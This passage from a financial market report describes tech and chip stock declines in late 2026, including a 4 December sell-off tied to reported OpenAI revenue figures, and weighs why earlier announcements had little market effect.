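- On Wednesday chipmakers retreated and Nvidia lost over 3%, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) links Nvidia's fall to lawmakers who were not convinced by Huang's explanations. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, did worst of all. On 14 September it had gained 2.79%.
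- On Thursday the Composite rose about 0.3%.

The losses on Friday 4 December looked more like September's, with suppliers of computing power again doing much worse than communication services, the sector that includes two of their biggest customers. AMD fell 8.0%, and Broadcom and Nvidia 7.8% each, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). CoreWeave lost 12.2% and Oracle 9.5%. The S&P 500's technology sector fell 3.8%. Communication services was not among the three weakest sectors in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), so it can't have lost more than about 0.7%.

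The cause was different, however. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales rate projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Nvidia had also delayed a quarterly filing, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, called the revenue figure arguably the worst news since the sell-off began, because it challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially.

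The announcements of 30 November may have had so little visible effect for several reasons. A six-week delay at one company is close to the mildest kind of slowdown, and the developer still needs its chips. Investors had also heard a similar call in September and seen spending continue. Chip shares were much cheaper than at their October record, so some of the risk may already have been in the price. The essay appeared during a strong recovery, which could have hidden a small negative reaction. One day of trading isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.
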